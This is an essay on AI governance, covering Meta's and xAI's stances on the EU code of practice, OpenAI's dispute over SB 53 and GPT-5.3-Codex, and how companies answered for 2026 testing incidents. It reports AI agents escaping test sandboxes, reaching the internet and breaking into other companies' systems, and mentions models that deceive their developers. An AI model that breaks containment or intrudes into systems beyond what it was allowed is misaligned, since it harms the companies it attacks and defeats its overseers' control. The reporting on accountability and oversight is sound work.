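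OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but Meta refused. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond the AI Act. His objection is reasonable, since the code is long and regulators can use it to judge compliance, and refusing openly is better than signing the code and ignoring it. But by refusing, Meta gave up an agreed way to show that it tests its models properly.

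xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It objected that other parts of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules overreached. Of the three chapters, it accepted the one closest to its critics' complaints, which makes its decision easier to defend than Meta's. The reviewers for the safety index nevertheless gave its safety framework a D.

### OpenAI's coding model and SB 53

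The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and treated it as its first to reach the "High" threshold for cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards its Preparedness Framework required at that level. These safeguards were meant to prevent misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers, rather than attacks by its users. If the allegation was correct, OpenAI violated SB 53 by failing to follow its own policy.

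OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied. It said the framework required those safeguards only if a model had both high cyber ability and the ability to act by itself over long periods, and that its tests had not shown the latter. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had relied on substitute measures because it had no definitive test for this kind of autonomy.

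OpenAI's reading is possible, but the company was interpreting its own sentence in its favour after an outsider complained. Under SB 53, a mistaken statement about compliance is not a violation if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, so ambiguous wording helps the company. Only the attorney general can bring a case, and he does not appear to have brought one over this model. Still, OpenAI had to give a more precise answer than companies usually gave critics in 2023, because the Midas Project could compare a published report with a published rule that OpenAI was legally bound to follow.

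### How companies answered for the 2026 testing incidents

In summer 2026 the companies had more serious failures to explain. *AISN #79* reported that AI agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure test environments and hacked into other companies (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

OpenAI published the most about its case, whose main victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Casar lists a technical presentation on 6 August at the security conference Black Hat and a long post on 26 August. OpenAI also let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine the records for six days under supervision. They were able to report embarrassing facts, including that OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity twice and the tests had continued. A company that only wanted to protect its reputation would hardly have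 invited them.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, it attributed the internet access to a mistake in setting up the tests, but also judged that its models had behaved recklessly by discounting evidence that the systems they had entered were real. That is a frank admission for a company that sells itself on safety, though the judgement is Anthropic's own. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases, which do not include a separate incident that British government testers reported.

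CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed its models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google had confirmed the same of its models. These incidents supported the Future of Life Institute's July complaint that companies did too little to examine the risks of using models internally.

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, was the lead signatory of a letter to OpenAI on 10 August. OpenAI replied on 31 August by referring him to the published material. On 2 September he called the reply "insufficient", objecting that OpenAI had withheld the logs and that the outside researchers had not seen everything the models wrote and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. The researchers therefore could not investigate the first breach in May or a reported compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

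OpenAI may have had good reasons to keep the logs private, since they could contain attack methods or the victims' data. Those reasons do not explain why it left some of Casar's other questions unanswered. He asked how many times its models had gained unauthorised internet access, whether it had told any government agency, and how it had classified the models under its Preparedness Framework before the tests began. OpenAI could have answered most of this with a number, a yes or no, and a date, without helping an attacker. Casar wrote that OpenAI acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote to its reply but did not describe them or say how many there were.

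The classification question matters most for SB 53 because it bears on whether OpenAI was following its own framework. The law's incident rules may help less. They require a report when a model escapes control only if someone dies or is injured. They also cover a model that deceives its developer in a way that greatly raises the risk of catastrophe, but not if this happens in a test designed to provoke deception. A break-in that damages computers but hurts nobody might meet neither definition, which lends some support to OpenAI's request in August that California add to the law.

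Casar asked for full answers by 15 September, but an individual member of Congress can't force a company to reply. The European Commission can demand documents and, since August 2026, fine a developer that withholds them. By mid-October it had reportedly asked both OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research covers tests on unreleased models. If they are right, the Act would not require the companies to explain the kind of testing in which these incidents happened.
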